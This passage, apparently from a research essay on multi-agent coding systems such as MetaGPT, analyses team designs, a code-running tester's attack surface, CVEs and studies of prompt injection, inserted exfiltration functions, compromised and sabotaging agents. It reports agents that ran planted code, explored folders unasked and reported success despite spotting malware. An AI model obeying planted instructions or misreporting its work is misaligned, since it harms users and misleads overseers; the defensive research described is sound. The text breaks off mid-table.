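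Another failure resembles a test-and-repair loop that never finds the cause. An agent looked up a column in a table and got an error because the column's name contained an extra space. It then tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty result, and kept failing until it ran out of attempts. For TaskWeaver, more rounds helped considerably up to about 10 and very little after that.

The task-graph experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of roles themselves, because one of the teams had none. That team's five agents received identical prompts and coordinated by sending messages to everyone. Each team attempted each of the three tasks 10 times with each of the two models.

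| | MetaGPT's five roles | Five identical agents | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 34% | 74% | 80% |
| Data analysis | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Debugging | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Library extension | 6% | 27% | 40% |
| Tokens | 397,000 | 419,000 | 148,000 |
| Minutes | 11.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

Five identical agents without roles used about as many tokens as five agents with MetaGPT's roles, but they were more than twice as accurate and finished in a third of the time. The difference in overall accuracy between the identical agents and LATTE could be due to chance. LATTE's clearer advantage is that it used about a third as many tokens.

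This shows that capable recent models can divide up work without job titles, which weakens the case for fixing the titles in advance. It does not prove that the roles caused MetaGPT's weaker results, because the original 2023 release also had a rigid plan and misplaced files. The identical agents also received the latest test results automatically at the start of every round, while MetaGPT's agents had to wait for the tester, which worked last.

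### One agent with the same budget

An agent that does the whole job avoids hand-overs. If it decides to store only the month of each expense, the user's request for spending "this month" is still in its prompt, so it might notice that the year is missing. It also avoids the tokens that a team uses to read each other's documents. But its prompt grows with every file and error message, and it may be slow to question its earlier decisions.

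The evidence from 2026 mostly favours single agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports Xu and colleagues' finding that single agents with the same tools and retrieved information often matched or outperformed teams at a much lower cost. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite other research in which self-organising teams often failed to outperform a single expert model. Neither result is specific to simulated software companies, and teams may still do better on some tasks.

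Dividing the work may help with writing tests. In the AgentCoder experiments, a test designer that had not seen the code wrote correct tests more often than an agent that wrote the code and then the tests. But a user could get that benefit with two separate calls to the same model, without a product manager, an architect or a project manager.

Large jobs with independent parts may also benefit from a team, because several agents can work on them at once. Mieczkowski and colleagues chose tasks with such parts but did not test a single agent, so their results show which team was best but not whether a team was worth using instead of a single agent. Their 300 runs cost about $510. At the same average price, 60 runs with a single agent would have added about $100.

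## How a tester that runs code exposes the machine

In a simulated software company, language models turn a request into documents, then code, then a running process. Hong and colleagues present this automatic sequence, from requirement analysis to execution and debugging, as a strength of MetaGPT. But it also gives anyone who can influence the initial text some chance of influencing what runs on the user's machine. A tester with execution rights therefore enlarges the system's attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker's input can influence it.

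### From a web page to a running process

Suppose the product manager of the expense tracker looks up competing products and opens a web page that ranks them. The stranger who wrote the page included a paragraph, which human visitors may never notice, telling AI systems that every expense tracker must copy its records to a certain online service. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The model can mistake the page's text for its real instructions because the product manager's prompt contains both.

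If it does, the stranger's paragraph changes form at every stage:

| Stage | What the paragraph has become | What it can do at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Text in the product manager's prompt | Mislead the product manager |
| PRD | A requirement to back up the records online | Mislead the architect |
| Design | A planned file, *backup.py*, with a function that sends the records | Mislead the project manager and the engineer |
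| Code | Instructions to read the records and open a connection | Nothing until something runs them |
| Test | A few lines that load *backup.py* and call its function | Nothing until something runs them |
| Execution | A process under the user's account | Read files, use keys and open connections |

The PRD no longer contains the original wording. An online backup looks like an ordinary feature to the architect, so a filter that searches the design for suspicious commands would find nothing. As with the missing year, each later agent can do its job properly and still pass the problem on.

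The hand-overs can also hinder the attacker, because any of them may drop the planted feature. If each of four hand-overs (page to PRD, PRD to design, design to code, code to test) independently preserves the feature 80% of the time, it reaches execution in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of runs. The 80% is invented, though researchers have measured how often real attacks succeed. But one web page can reach many teams, so an attacker could tolerate a much lower success rate.

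This path depends on the product manager's web search and the tester's test runs, and a MetaGPT installation may lack either one. Outside text can also reach the agents in other ways. If a business offers the simulated company as an online service, every customer's request is outside text. An existing project may contain files that strangers wrote. The test-and-repair loop also puts a program's output into an agent's next prompt, so if a test downloads a web page and prints it, the page's text reaches the agent that does the repairs.

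The code may run without anyone checking it first. MetaGPT's workflow checks only whether code is finished before sending it to the tester, so an online backup program that works as designed would pass.

### What changes when the code runs

Until the tester runs the code, the damage is limited to bad files in the project folder. The user can read the PRD, wonder why an expense tracker needs an online backup, and delete the requirement. The file *backup.py* is harmless as long as nothing loads it. Once it runs, the code has the permissions of the user's account and can reach the model provider's access key. If the key is stolen, the user has to cancel it with the provider, because deleting *backup.py* will not recover it.

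A test can run harmful code without calling a harmful function. When one Python file imports another, Python immediately runs any code in the imported file that is outside a function. A test that imports *report.py* to check the March total therefore runs that code too. The code could send files over the network even if the total is correct and the test passes.

A tester that runs code takes away the user's chance to read the program first or try it on a spare computer. For a user who would run the finished program unread on the same machine anyway, the tester mostly brings the danger forward by a few minutes. But the tester also runs drafts that the user never sees. If the engineer removes a harmful line during the third round of repairs, the line has already run twice, and the final code contains no trace of it.

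### CVE-2024-23750

A CVE is a public identifier for a known software security flaw. CVE-2024-23750, published on 22 January 2024, identifies a flaw in MetaGPT's tester. According to INCIBE, the QaEngineer role in releases up to 0.6.4 could execute arbitrary code because its *run_script()* function passed shell metacharacters to *subprocess.Popen*.

*Popen* belongs to Python's *subprocess* module, which MetaGPT uses to start other programs. Metacharacters are symbols with a special meaning to a shell, such as those that end one command and begin another. Suppose a program builds a command from "run the file" and a file name. If the name contains such a symbol and a shell interprets the whole line, the shell may run the file named before the symbol and treat the rest as a new command.

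The usual fix is to keep the command separate from its inputs. The software gives the operating system a list in which the program to start and the file name are separate items. No shell interprets the file name, so symbols in it have no special effect. Programmers can also quote the input, which means marking it so that the shell takes every character literally.

The flaw has a severity of 8.8 out of 10 under CVSS, a common scoring system for security flaws. For a flaw whose effects stay within the rights of the affected program, version 3.1 of the system calculates:

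```
Impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
Exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U
Score          = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal
                 (maximum 10)
```

*C*, *I* and *A* measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, that is, whether an attacker can read data, change it or make the system unusable. All three are high and count 0.56 each, which gives an impact of 5.87. The other letters describe how easily an attacker can use the flaw, which in this case is possible over a network (*V* = 0.85), without special conditions (*K* = 0.77), with an ordinary user's privileges (*P* = 0.62) and without help from a victim (*U* = 0.85). These values give an exploitability of 2.84. Impact and exploitability add up to 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

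The score describes the flaw at its worst, and the danger to a particular user depends on the installation. Someone who runs MetaGPT alone and never turns on the tests does not start the tester. According to an assessment listed on OpenCVE, a site that tracks security flaws, a demonstration of the attack exists and a successful attack has a "total" technical impact, but attackers cannot readily automate it.

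### Whether MetaGPT fixed it

The databases list different releases as containing the flaw. GCVE's *PYSEC-2024-9* (2024) copies an entry from the Python community's advisory database, while OSV's *GHSA-g7ph-8423-pf4j* (2024) copies one that GitHub reviewed.

| Database | Affected releases | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| GCVE | Up to 0.6.4 | 0.6.5 |
| INCIBE | Up to 0.6.4 | None named |
| OSV | Up to 0.6.6 | None named |
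| GitLab | Up to 0.6.6 | No solution available |

Only GCVE's entry claims a fix, and the claim is weak. The entry last changed about six hours after it was published and links to no repair. Whoever wrote it may have read "through 0.6.4" and assumed that the next release was safe. GitHub reviewed its own entry about 14 hours later and last changed it on 16 February. That entry explicitly includes 0.6.5 and 0.6.6 among the affected releases, and GitLab gives the same range.

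The release history also gives no evidence of a fix in 0.6.5. MetaGPT's package page lists that release, but the mirror of the code repository on Morph has no label for it. The label for 0.6.6 describes a change to how MetaGPT handles errors from OpenAI's software and does not mention the tester.

Releases 0.6.5 and 0.6.6 were therefore probably still vulnerable. It is less clear whether later releases are, because a range that ends at 0.6.6 implies that 0.6.7 is safe, but none of the four databases identifies a fix in that release or any later one. An automatic scanner that uses the Python database would pass 0.6.5, while one that uses GitHub's would warn about it. Neither would report this flaw in 0.8.2, even if the faulty line were still there.

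### A faulty command and a risky design

Even if MetaGPT's developers built the tester's command perfectly, the test would still load *backup.py*, and the process would still send the records to the stranger's service. A perfect command would start exactly one process, Python with the intended test file, and no file name could add a second command. But the tester's job is to run programs that a model wrote, and quoting doesn't affect what those programs do.

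Vulnerability databases classify CVE-2024-23750 differently. GitLab lists it as operating-system command injection, which concerns how a program builds a command. INCIBE and OSV use the broader category of code injection, which here means getting an attacker's code into what a system executes. Building the command correctly would remove the fault that GitLab classifies, but an attacker who can influence the engineer could still get code into the project.

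The flaw probably added little risk for a lone user who already lets the tester run generated code without limits. It matters more when a developer checks or isolates the code. The developer might scan each program for network connections before the tester runs it but not scan the file names, and a command hidden in a name would get past that scan. Or the developer might run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but build the command outside it, so the hidden command could run outside the sandbox too.

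Repairing the command is therefore necessary for other protections to work, though it does not replace them.

### Installing what the program needs

Generated code often needs software packages that the machine lacks, such as a charting library, as the manual corrections to MetaGPT's programs showed. There is therefore a strong reason for a repair loop to install packages by itself.

Installing packages brings in code that neither the user nor the agents wrote. Python packages come in two main forms, and MetaGPT is available as both on its package page. A source distribution can run its author's code while the installer builds it, so harmful code can run before the first test starts. With a prebuilt package, called a wheel, the installer normally just copies files into place, but the package's code runs when the program loads it.

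Pydantic's documentation describes a code runner, unrelated to MetaGPT, that installs packages when the code runs. The code can list the packages it needs. Otherwise, the runner works out what to install from the import lines, which name the modules to load. In the documentation's example, the code imports *numpy*, a common library for calculations, and the runner installs it. This is convenient, but it means a model can choose which third-party code is installed on the machine by writing a single line.

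The name in that line may be wrong. A module and the package that contains it can have different names. Python programs import *yaml*, for example, but the package is called PyYAML. A language model can also invent a plausible package name. Usually no such package exists, so the installation fails and the error goes back to the engineer. If an attacker has already published a package under the invented name, the installation succeeds and delivers the attacker's code. The attack is practical if models often invent the same names, because the attacker can publish packages under those names in advance.

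A repair loop makes it harder to notice that the system has installed a malicious package. When a test fails because a package is missing, the system installs it and the error disappears, so the repair looks successful to the agent. The package could even contain the function the engineer expected, along with code that copies the access key.

This route requires neither a planted web page nor a flaw in how MetaGPT builds a command. None of the MetaGPT advisories discussed here reports such an attack, so it is a risk of the design, not a recorded incident. It also differs from the ordinary risk of installing software. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, lists 148 dependencies for MetaGPT itself. Any of them could turn out to be harmful, but people chose them and many other users have installed them, which is not true of a package name the model has just produced.

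### The advisories of 2026

In 2026, researchers published a series of flaws in other parts of MetaGPT. Most of them fall into three groups by cause.

Python can run text as a program. Developers sometimes use this ability to convert text such as "[4.20, 10.00]" into a list of numbers, although safer functions accept only data. If text run this way contains an instruction where the developer expected a number, Python carries out the instruction. MetaGPT often has to convert text into lists because its agents write parts of their documents in Python's list notation.

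Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Foundation Agents MetaGPT actionoutput_str_to_mapping Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes one such case. The function named in the title did not properly check a piece of text before using it to execute Python code, and an attacker could exploit this without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0761* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists MetaGPT release 0.8.1 as vulnerable. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend, reports flaws to developers before publishing them.

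Three more flaws followed in April. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5971* (2026) concerns *xml_fill*, a function in MetaGPT's code for handling XML, a text format that marks each item with a tag. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6110* (2026) concerns a solver for Tree of Thought, a technique in which a model explores several lines of reasoning. GCVE (2026) lists a code-injection flaw in the function that checks solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems. This function resembles the tester because checking a solution normally means running it.

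Two functions in the same file, *Terminal.run_command* and *Bash.run*, allow command injection, the same general kind of fault as the tester's 2024 flaw. So does *get_mime_type*, which GCVE lists in a file of general helper functions. A developer looking for dangerous code would probably start with the terminal and might overlook this helper, because its name suggests that it only identifies a file's type.

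Fully fixing a terminal tool would only stop an input from adding a second command. An agent misled by an attacker could still request a harmful command directly.

**Unsafe deserialization.** To save an agent's messages, a program serializes them, or converts them into a form it can store, and later deserializes them to rebuild the messages. MetaGPT gained serialization in version 0.6.0, in January 2024. Some storage formats can contain instructions for rebuilding the data, so an attacker who supplies a false message may get code to run when the program loads it. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Foundation Agents MetaGPT deserialize_message Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes such a flaw, also with a severity of 9.8. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10566* (2026), from June, describes another in a function that checks the structured content of messages, which an attacker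 can exploit only from the machine itself.

| Function | Published in 2026 | Severity | Listed as affected | Listed fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *actionoutput_str_to_mapping* | 9 January | 9.8 | 0.8.1 | None |
| *deserialize_message* | 9 January | 9.8 | No release named | None |
| *ActionNode.xml_fill* | 9 April | 7.3 | Up to 0.8.1 | None |
| *check_solution* | 9 April | Not given | Up to 0.8.1 | None |
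| *Terminal.run_command* | 9 April | 7.3 | Up to 0.8.1 | 0.8.2, doubtful |
| *Bash.run* | 9 April | 7.3 | Up to 0.8.1 | None |
| *get_mime_type* | 9 April | Not given | Up to 0.8.1 | None |
| *generate_thoughts* | 12 April | 7.3 | Up to 0.8.2 | None |
| *Message.check_instruct_content* | 2 June | 5.3 | Up to 0.8.2 | None |

GitLab also lists two flaws in MetaGPT releases up to 0.8.2 that fit none of these groups. One could let an attacker choose a web address for MetaGPT to fetch when it decodes an image. The other, in a component for the game Minecraft, could let another website forge a request that reaches a function that evaluates code.

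The Zero Day Initiative's flaws and the terminal flaws are equally easy to exploit on this scale, so the gap between their scores reflects only the assumed damage. In the formula above, raising *P* from 0.62 to 0.85, because the attacker needs no account, raises the score from 8.8 to 9.8. Rating all three kinds of damage as low (0.22 instead of 0.56) then lowers it to 7.3. A low rating is hard to reconcile with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands, unless the account that runs MetaGPT has very few rights.

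### Fixes and the maintainers' response

The Zero Day Initiative reported both flaws to the developers on 19 September 2025. It asked for updates in October and November, announced in December that it would publish the flaws, and published them on 9 January 2026, 112 days after the report. Neither flaw's timeline records a reply. The only protection the organisation recommends is to restrict interaction with the product. A user who checked Cloudsmith's listing in December 2025 would have seen no active CVEs for release 0.8.2, although the developers had known about both flaws for nearly three months.

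The later advisories also describe reports that had gone unanswered, although MetaGPT's package page promises an answer to all questions within two to three business days. For four of the five flaws published on 9 April, someone had informed the project through a pull request, a proposed change to the code that may already contain a usable fix. For the flaws published on 12 April and 2 June, someone had filed an issue report.

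The developers may have responded since these notices were written. However, 0.8.2 is still the newest release on the package page, and the last code change listed in RepoPilot's June summary predates the April advisories.

The exception is *Terminal.run_command*. GitLab and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2644* (2026) both list it as fixed in 0.8.2, but the dates make this unlikely. Cloudsmith's December 2025 listing describes 0.8.2 as nine months old, so it was released around March 2025, more than a year before the advisory. Morph's mirror shows that the release included pull request 1732, and the flaw was reported in issue 1929. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in a single sequence, so the report came after the release.

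The repair GitLab links to is in another user's copy of MetaGPT, and the notice doesn't show that it was added to the official version. The databases may list the flaw as fixed in 0.8.2 only because it was reported in versions "up to 0.8.1". The claim about 0.6.5 two years earlier probably arose the same way. Users of 0.8.2 should assume that the flaw is still there. The same caution applies to GitLab's entry for *Bash.run*, which lists 0.8.1 as the last affected release but gives no solution.

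### Whether removing the tester would remove the exposure

Without the tester, MetaGPT would no longer run generated tests as part of its normal procedure or call the faulty *run_script()* for the tester. In the expense tracker, *backup.py* would run only if the user ran it. This reduces the risk, and a user who only wants a draft to read loses little by leaving the tests off.

None of the functions named in the 2026 advisories is the tester's own run function. If MetaGPT evaluates a model's reply as code, text can lead to a running process in far fewer steps than the route through five roles. For example, the product manager could read a page and write a reply that contains an instruction, which MetaGPT then runs while parsing the reply. The advisories don't list which roles use these functions, so it is unclear how many roles are exposed in this way, but they could include agents that have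 no tools.

Other parts of MetaGPT also run code by design. The engineer in later versions may have a terminal, and the Data Interpreter has to execute the analyses it writes. A user who turns off the tester but keeps either of these still has a role that can run code.

The remaining exposure depends on who can supply text. Someone who types requests at home, with no web search and no terminal, gives strangers few ways to reach the vulnerable functions, even though the notices describe most of the flaws as remotely exploitable. A business that accepts requests from the public is much more exposed. On release 0.8.2, removing the tester would still leave it exposed through *generate_thoughts*, which a remote attacker can exploit and for which GitLab lists no fix.

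## What experiments show about attacks on these teams

The backup example used an invented chance that a planted feature survives each hand-over. Researchers have measured how often real attacks on teams of agents succeed, but such studies are still rare. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a literature review, found that only 11 of 114 studies reported security problems. Each experiment below covers only part of the route from a planted web page through all five MetaGPT roles to the tester.

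### What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the goal defined by the study. These goals differ so much that a 90% rate in one study can be less alarming than a 45% rate in another.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) counts an attack as successful when the agents try to run the attacker's program, which harms the machine they work on. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) counts how often an inserted function remains in the finished code. *Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the finished software can harm the person who runs it. The last two studies measure harm to the delivered software, not to the machine that built it.

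In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measure how many correct answers a team of agents loses when one agent makes mistakes. None of their experiments involves stealing data or taking over a machine. This research group is different from the one behind AgentCoder.

The two kinds of harm are harder to separate when the tester runs code, because a harmful function in the product can also run on the user's machine during the tests. Neither Bowers's team nor Wang's measured how often that happens.

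### Hostile files and web pages

In the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, the user and all the agents are honest. The attacker controls only a file or web page that the user asks the agents to look at. Its content is designed to make the agents run a short program that would give the attacker remote control of the machine. The researchers altered the agent that executes code so that it recorded the attempt instead of running the program.

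Researchers tested three frameworks for building teams of agents. For MetaGPT, they used the Data Interpreter, the data-analysis role that runs its own code, rather than the five-role simulated company.

| Framework | Web page | Local file |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, with three ways of coordinating the agents | 58–64% | 67–77% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 58% |
| MetaGPT's Data Interpreter | 45% | 3% |

These rates are averages over several models, and results varied widely by model. The web page attack succeeded against the Data Interpreter in 90% of attempts with GPT-4o and 88% with GPT-4o mini, but in only 14% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The averages are also hard to reproduce. For one AutoGen set-up, the rates for the four models average about 77%, but the published average is 58%. The local file attack almost never worked against MetaGPT, and it is unclear why.

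The models' refusals gave little protection. When a user directly asked GPT-4o to run such a program, it refused 72% of the time and never ran it. With the hostile web page, AutoGen teams using the same model tried to run the program in 58% to 73% of attempts.

Triedman and colleagues explain this with the "confused deputy", a term from computer security for a program that has legitimate rights and uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. One agent reads the page and passes on what it found. The coordinating agent treats this as a report from another agent on the team and acts on it. The backup example has the same weakness. Earlier kinds of prompt injection, which target a single agent, succeeded in at most 1% of attempts.

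Agents also failed to pass on warnings. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the coordinator, which then told it to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the user asked only for a description of a harmless file. The agents described it, then explored the folder without being asked, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

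A team that cannot run code would score zero in this study by definition, so the results show how often an existing ability to run code can be misused, but not how much risk a tester adds to a particular company. The researchers used models from 2024 and tested no defences.

### Running tests in someone else's project

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on running tests, though they studied single coding agents instead of teams. They planted hostile code in copies of 20 real open-source projects and gave an agent one of four jobs. An attack succeeded if the agent's environment sent a planted secret to a server the researchers controlled. They ran each job about 480 times, using the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4.

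| Job | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The hostile code was reachable through a configuration file in the installation job and through a test file in the other three jobs. Its location therefore does not explain why running the tests was about five times as dangerous as fixing a bug. An agent that runs the tests executes the hostile code as part of the job, while one that fixes a bug reads and changes selected files and may never execute it.

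Running the tests was also the riskiest job with GPT-5.5 and with two other coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, and it produced the fewest warnings. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat test files as part of the project's equipment rather than as something to inspect. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

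These findings apply most directly to a simulated company that works on an existing project. When MetaGPT starts a new expense tracker, its own tester writes the tests, so an attacker would first have to influence the tester or the engineer.

### Why passing tests do not reveal an added function

Bowers and colleagues assume that the attacker can already change what the coder has written, either as an insider or by having broken into the messages between agents. In their experiments, the attacker adds a function designed to send a password file to an outside address. The researchers built their own small teams with AutoGen, gave them the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, and ran each experiment three times.

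In a team of one coder and one tester using GPT-4.1-mini, a single insertion survived in 92.48% of cases. The team's accuracy was about 96% with or without the attack.

The tester missed the function because a test checks only the functions it calls. If someone adds a second function to the expense tracker's *report.py* to copy files to a stranger, *monthly_total* still returns the right sum for March and passes its test. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they don't check whether the program also does something it shouldn't.

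The insertion disappeared much more often with weaker models:

| Coder-tester team | Accuracy under attack | A single insertion survives |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 24% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 92% |

The two columns are similar because the attacker changes only the first draft. If that draft passes its tests, the team delivers it with the added function. If it fails, the coder writes a new draft, and the function is usually gone. A weak coder therefore removes the attacker's code by accident while repairing its own mistakes. (One sentence by Bowers and colleagues has this the wrong way round and makes success depend on the first draft failing, but their figures fit the explanation given here.)

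When the attacker altered every draft, the function survived in 100% of cases with all three models. Repairs no longer helped because each new draft contained the function again.

### What a reviewer adds, and what it costs

Bowers and colleagues then added a reviewer, which must approve the code before the tester receives it. The next table gives their results with GPT-4.1-mini. Call counts are totals for all 164 problems.

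| | Coder | Coder and tester | Coder, reviewer and tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| A single insertion survives | 100% | 92.48% | 1.42% |
| Repeated insertions survive | 100% | 100% | 6.71% |
| Calls without an attack | 164 | 347 | 529 |
| Calls with a single insertion | 164 | 350 | 847 |
| Calls with repeated insertions | 164 | 350 | 1,153 |

The reviewer's instructions asked only about correctness. It did not make the programs noticeably more accurate, but it caught almost every insertion. Unlike a test, it reads the whole program, and a function that sends passwords to a stranger stands out in the solution to a short puzzle. Bowers and colleagues think GPT-4.1-mini's safety training also helped. They had expected the reviewer to catch every case because the function was so obviously malicious, and they consider even 6.71% high.

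The team needed more than three times as many calls as a coder alone, even without an attack. Attacks added more calls because each rejection sent the code back to the coder. With repeated insertions, the team needed seven calls per problem.

A reviewer's effectiveness also depends on its model. With Code Llama and Mistral, about 95% of repeated insertions survived the review. Only about 20% of single insertions survived, but coder-tester teams without a reviewer had already reduced that to 24% and 27%.

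Bowers and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reviewer approves the code in its last round, which happened in 6.71% of cases. In the other 93%, the reviewer withheld approval, but the user did not receive a clean program, because the reviewer never sees a clean draft if the attacker alters every one.

The main experiment does not show harm to a machine either. The researchers define an attack as successful if its code remains in the output and then runs in real use, but they measured only whether it remained. They did not add a line that calls the function until a later experiment. An extra function is also easy for the reviewer to notice in HumanEval, where each answer is a single function. It would be much less conspicuous in a project with thousands of lines.

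As an alternative to the reviewer, the researchers added a security agent at the end of the coder-tester team, solely to look for security problems in the finished code. With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack success rate fell to 0%, and the agent correctly passed 99% of clean programs. With Code Llama, the agent missed 63% of the insertions and raised a false alarm on about 27% of clean programs.

The security agent adds one call per problem, which brings the coder-tester team to about 511 calls, slightly fewer than the team with a reviewer. Under repeated insertions, the total would be about 514 instead of 1,153. It is lower largely because the agent judges only the final output and does not start new rounds of repair, so a user would get a warning but no replacement. A security reviewer can also be misled, and in the worst case Bowers and colleagues tested, most of the insertions got past it.

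### Malicious users and compromised agents

Wang and colleagues tested ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, which recruits its own experts. They took 40 ordinary requests from ChatDev's collection, such as one for a calculator, and combined each in turn with 12 harmful behaviours, including recording what a person types, showing fraudulent advertisements and locking files for ransom. The aim in each of the 480 cases was a program that works normally while secretly doing harm.

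The harmful task can enter in two ways. A malicious user can add it to the request, and the victims are then other people who later run the program. Alternatively, an honest user can use a team with compromised agents, whose instructions already contain the harmful task. The second case could arise if a company assembles its team from agents built by several suppliers.

| Attack success rate | ChatDev | MetaGPT | AgentVerse |
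|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | 93% | 45% | 71% |
| Malicious user, with defence | 20% | 5% | 22% |
| Compromised agents | 71% | 84% | 45% |
| Compromised agents, with defence | 26% | 77% | 3% |

MetaGPT is the most resistant system to malicious users but the least resistant to compromised agents. Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to MetaGPT showing the user's request only to its first agent, whereas ChatDev and AgentVerse share it with the whole team. A harmful task therefore has to survive several hand-overs before it reaches MetaGPT's engineer. When agents are compromised, the harmful task is already in the engineer's instructions, so the hand-overs offer no protection.

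Of the three systems, AgentVerse did best against compromised agents. The researchers think its group discussions stop a single agent from controlling a whole phase. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them separately, and the systems differ in many other ways.

A user would probably not notice the attack by trying out the program. The attacked programs scored about as well as the others on ChatDev's measures of completeness, executability and consistency. These measures don't detect whether a program does anything beyond what was requested, and neither do the tests in the coder-tester team.

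GPT-4o decided whether each finished program could carry out the harmful behaviour. It agreed with human judges on 86% of a sample of 407 programs. That agreement is high enough to distinguish 93% from 45%, but too low to interpret a gap of a few points.

The choice of model probably raised the rates too. All the figures in the table come from GPT-4o mini, which was the most vulnerable of the 13 models the researchers tried in ChatDev with a malicious user. The rate was 88% for Claude Sonnet 4, 63% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 42% for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

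Llama's rate was low because it was worse at programming, not because it was more cautious. The same was true of the weak coders in the insertion experiment. Llama refused or produced harmless software in fewer than 10% of cases, so nearly half of its programs apparently contained a harmful feature that did not work.

### Defending with more instructions

Wang and colleagues tested a defence that gives the agents extra instructions not to collect private data, copy code into other files or add harmful features, and to remove any such code they find. These instructions go into the agents' profiles to defend against a malicious user, and into the user's request to defend against compromised agents.

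I calculated the "with defence" rows in the table by subtraction. For example, the researchers report that the defence reduced the rate for ChatDev by 73%, which I read as percentage points. They also report that refusals rose by 72%. ChatDev had refused or produced harmless software in only about 2% of cases, so a relative increase of 72% would be far too small to explain the effect.

The defence worked well in most cases but hardly at all for MetaGPT with compromised agents, where the rate fell by only 7 points. The likely reason is that only the product manager reads the user's request, so a warning placed there may never reach the compromised engineer. The same feature protected MetaGPT from malicious users.

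Even where the defence worked, it was only an instruction to the models and did not restrict their permissions. Its rules also name much the same kinds of behaviour as the 12 in the test, so they might work less well against a harmful feature that nobody thought to list.

### Which role is the most dangerous to compromise

Wang and colleagues also compromised the design, coding and testing phases separately and in every combination. Compromising the design phase was the least useful to the attacker in MetaGPT and had a success rate close to zero in ChatDev. Coding was the most dangerous single phase in MetaGPT and AgentVerse, and testing was the most dangerous in ChatDev. Compromising every agent was not the most effective attack in any of the three systems. The researchers suggest that when every agent was compromised, the agents hesitated between the user's task and the hidden one.

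ChatDev's testing phase includes a programmer that changes the code after each error, and its changes are the last before delivery. This control over the final code could explain ChatDev's result even if no code were run, so the study does not show that a tester with execution rights is the most dangerous agent. In MetaGPT, where the testing phase contains only the tester, compromising the engineer was more effective than compromising the tester.

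The measure also misses part of the danger, because Wang and colleagues judged only the finished software. If a compromised tester copied the user's files during a test run but left the product clean, the attack would count as a failure.

Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent early in the process can do more damage than one later on. They rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made inconspicuous mistakes, then measured how many HumanEval problems a MetaGPT team using GPT-3.5 still solved. The unaltered team solved 50%, compared with 26.8% with a faulty engineer and 22% with a faulty product manager. The two faulty teams differed by only about eight problems, but the pattern is the opposite of that in the results on hidden features.

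The two findings are compatible because the attackers have different goals. Someone who wants to spoil the work can start with the requirements, since almost any error there can make the final program wrong. An attacker who wants to hide a particular function in the product is more likely to succeed near the end, because the function then has fewer hand-overs to survive intact.

### How the shape of the team affects the damage

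Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to know which team structure is most resilient to a faulty agent. They compared six systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. In a linear team, such as MetaGPT, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, such as a CAMEL pair, agents talk back and forth. In a hierarchical team, such as AgentVerse, a higher-level agent also oversees or judges the others' work.

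| Structure | Average loss, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 23.7 |
| Flat | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 5.5 |

The researchers think hierarchical teams did best because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same problem, so one bad answer is easier to spot. However, they tested only two systems for each structure, and the systems also differ in their roles and prompts, which could partly explain the ranking.

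One comparison shows that running the code can catch syntactic errors, which tend to stop a program, but can miss semantic errors, which leave it running but make it do the wrong thing. Self-collaboration, another linear team, has an analyst, a coder and a tester, and uses an outside compiler to check that the code runs. Its score fell from 76.2% to 75.6% when the researchers inserted syntactic errors, and to 40.9% when they inserted semantic ones. MetaGPT's score, as the researchers had set it up, fell from 50% to below 30% with either kind of error.

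The same problem occurred in a larger program, a Snake game built by a *CAMEL* pair with a faulty agent. The game still started, but the snake moved too fast to control and the left arrow key sent it upwards.

To limit the damage, Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger is an added instruction that lets each agent dispute the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages between the others and corrects them. A faulty coder had cut Self-collaboration's score from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two remedies together raised it to 75%. The researchers did not try the remedies on MetaGPT.

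A more recent experiment suggests that the linear structure was not the main problem. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, built a simplified MetaGPT team and told its engineer to hide small bugs in the code. In one version, the tester could write a report, but no agent could act on it. In the other, the report went to a fixer, which could change the code before delivery. Work moved in only one direction in both versions.

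| Model | Solved, honest engineer | Solved, sabotage without fixer | Solved, sabotage with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
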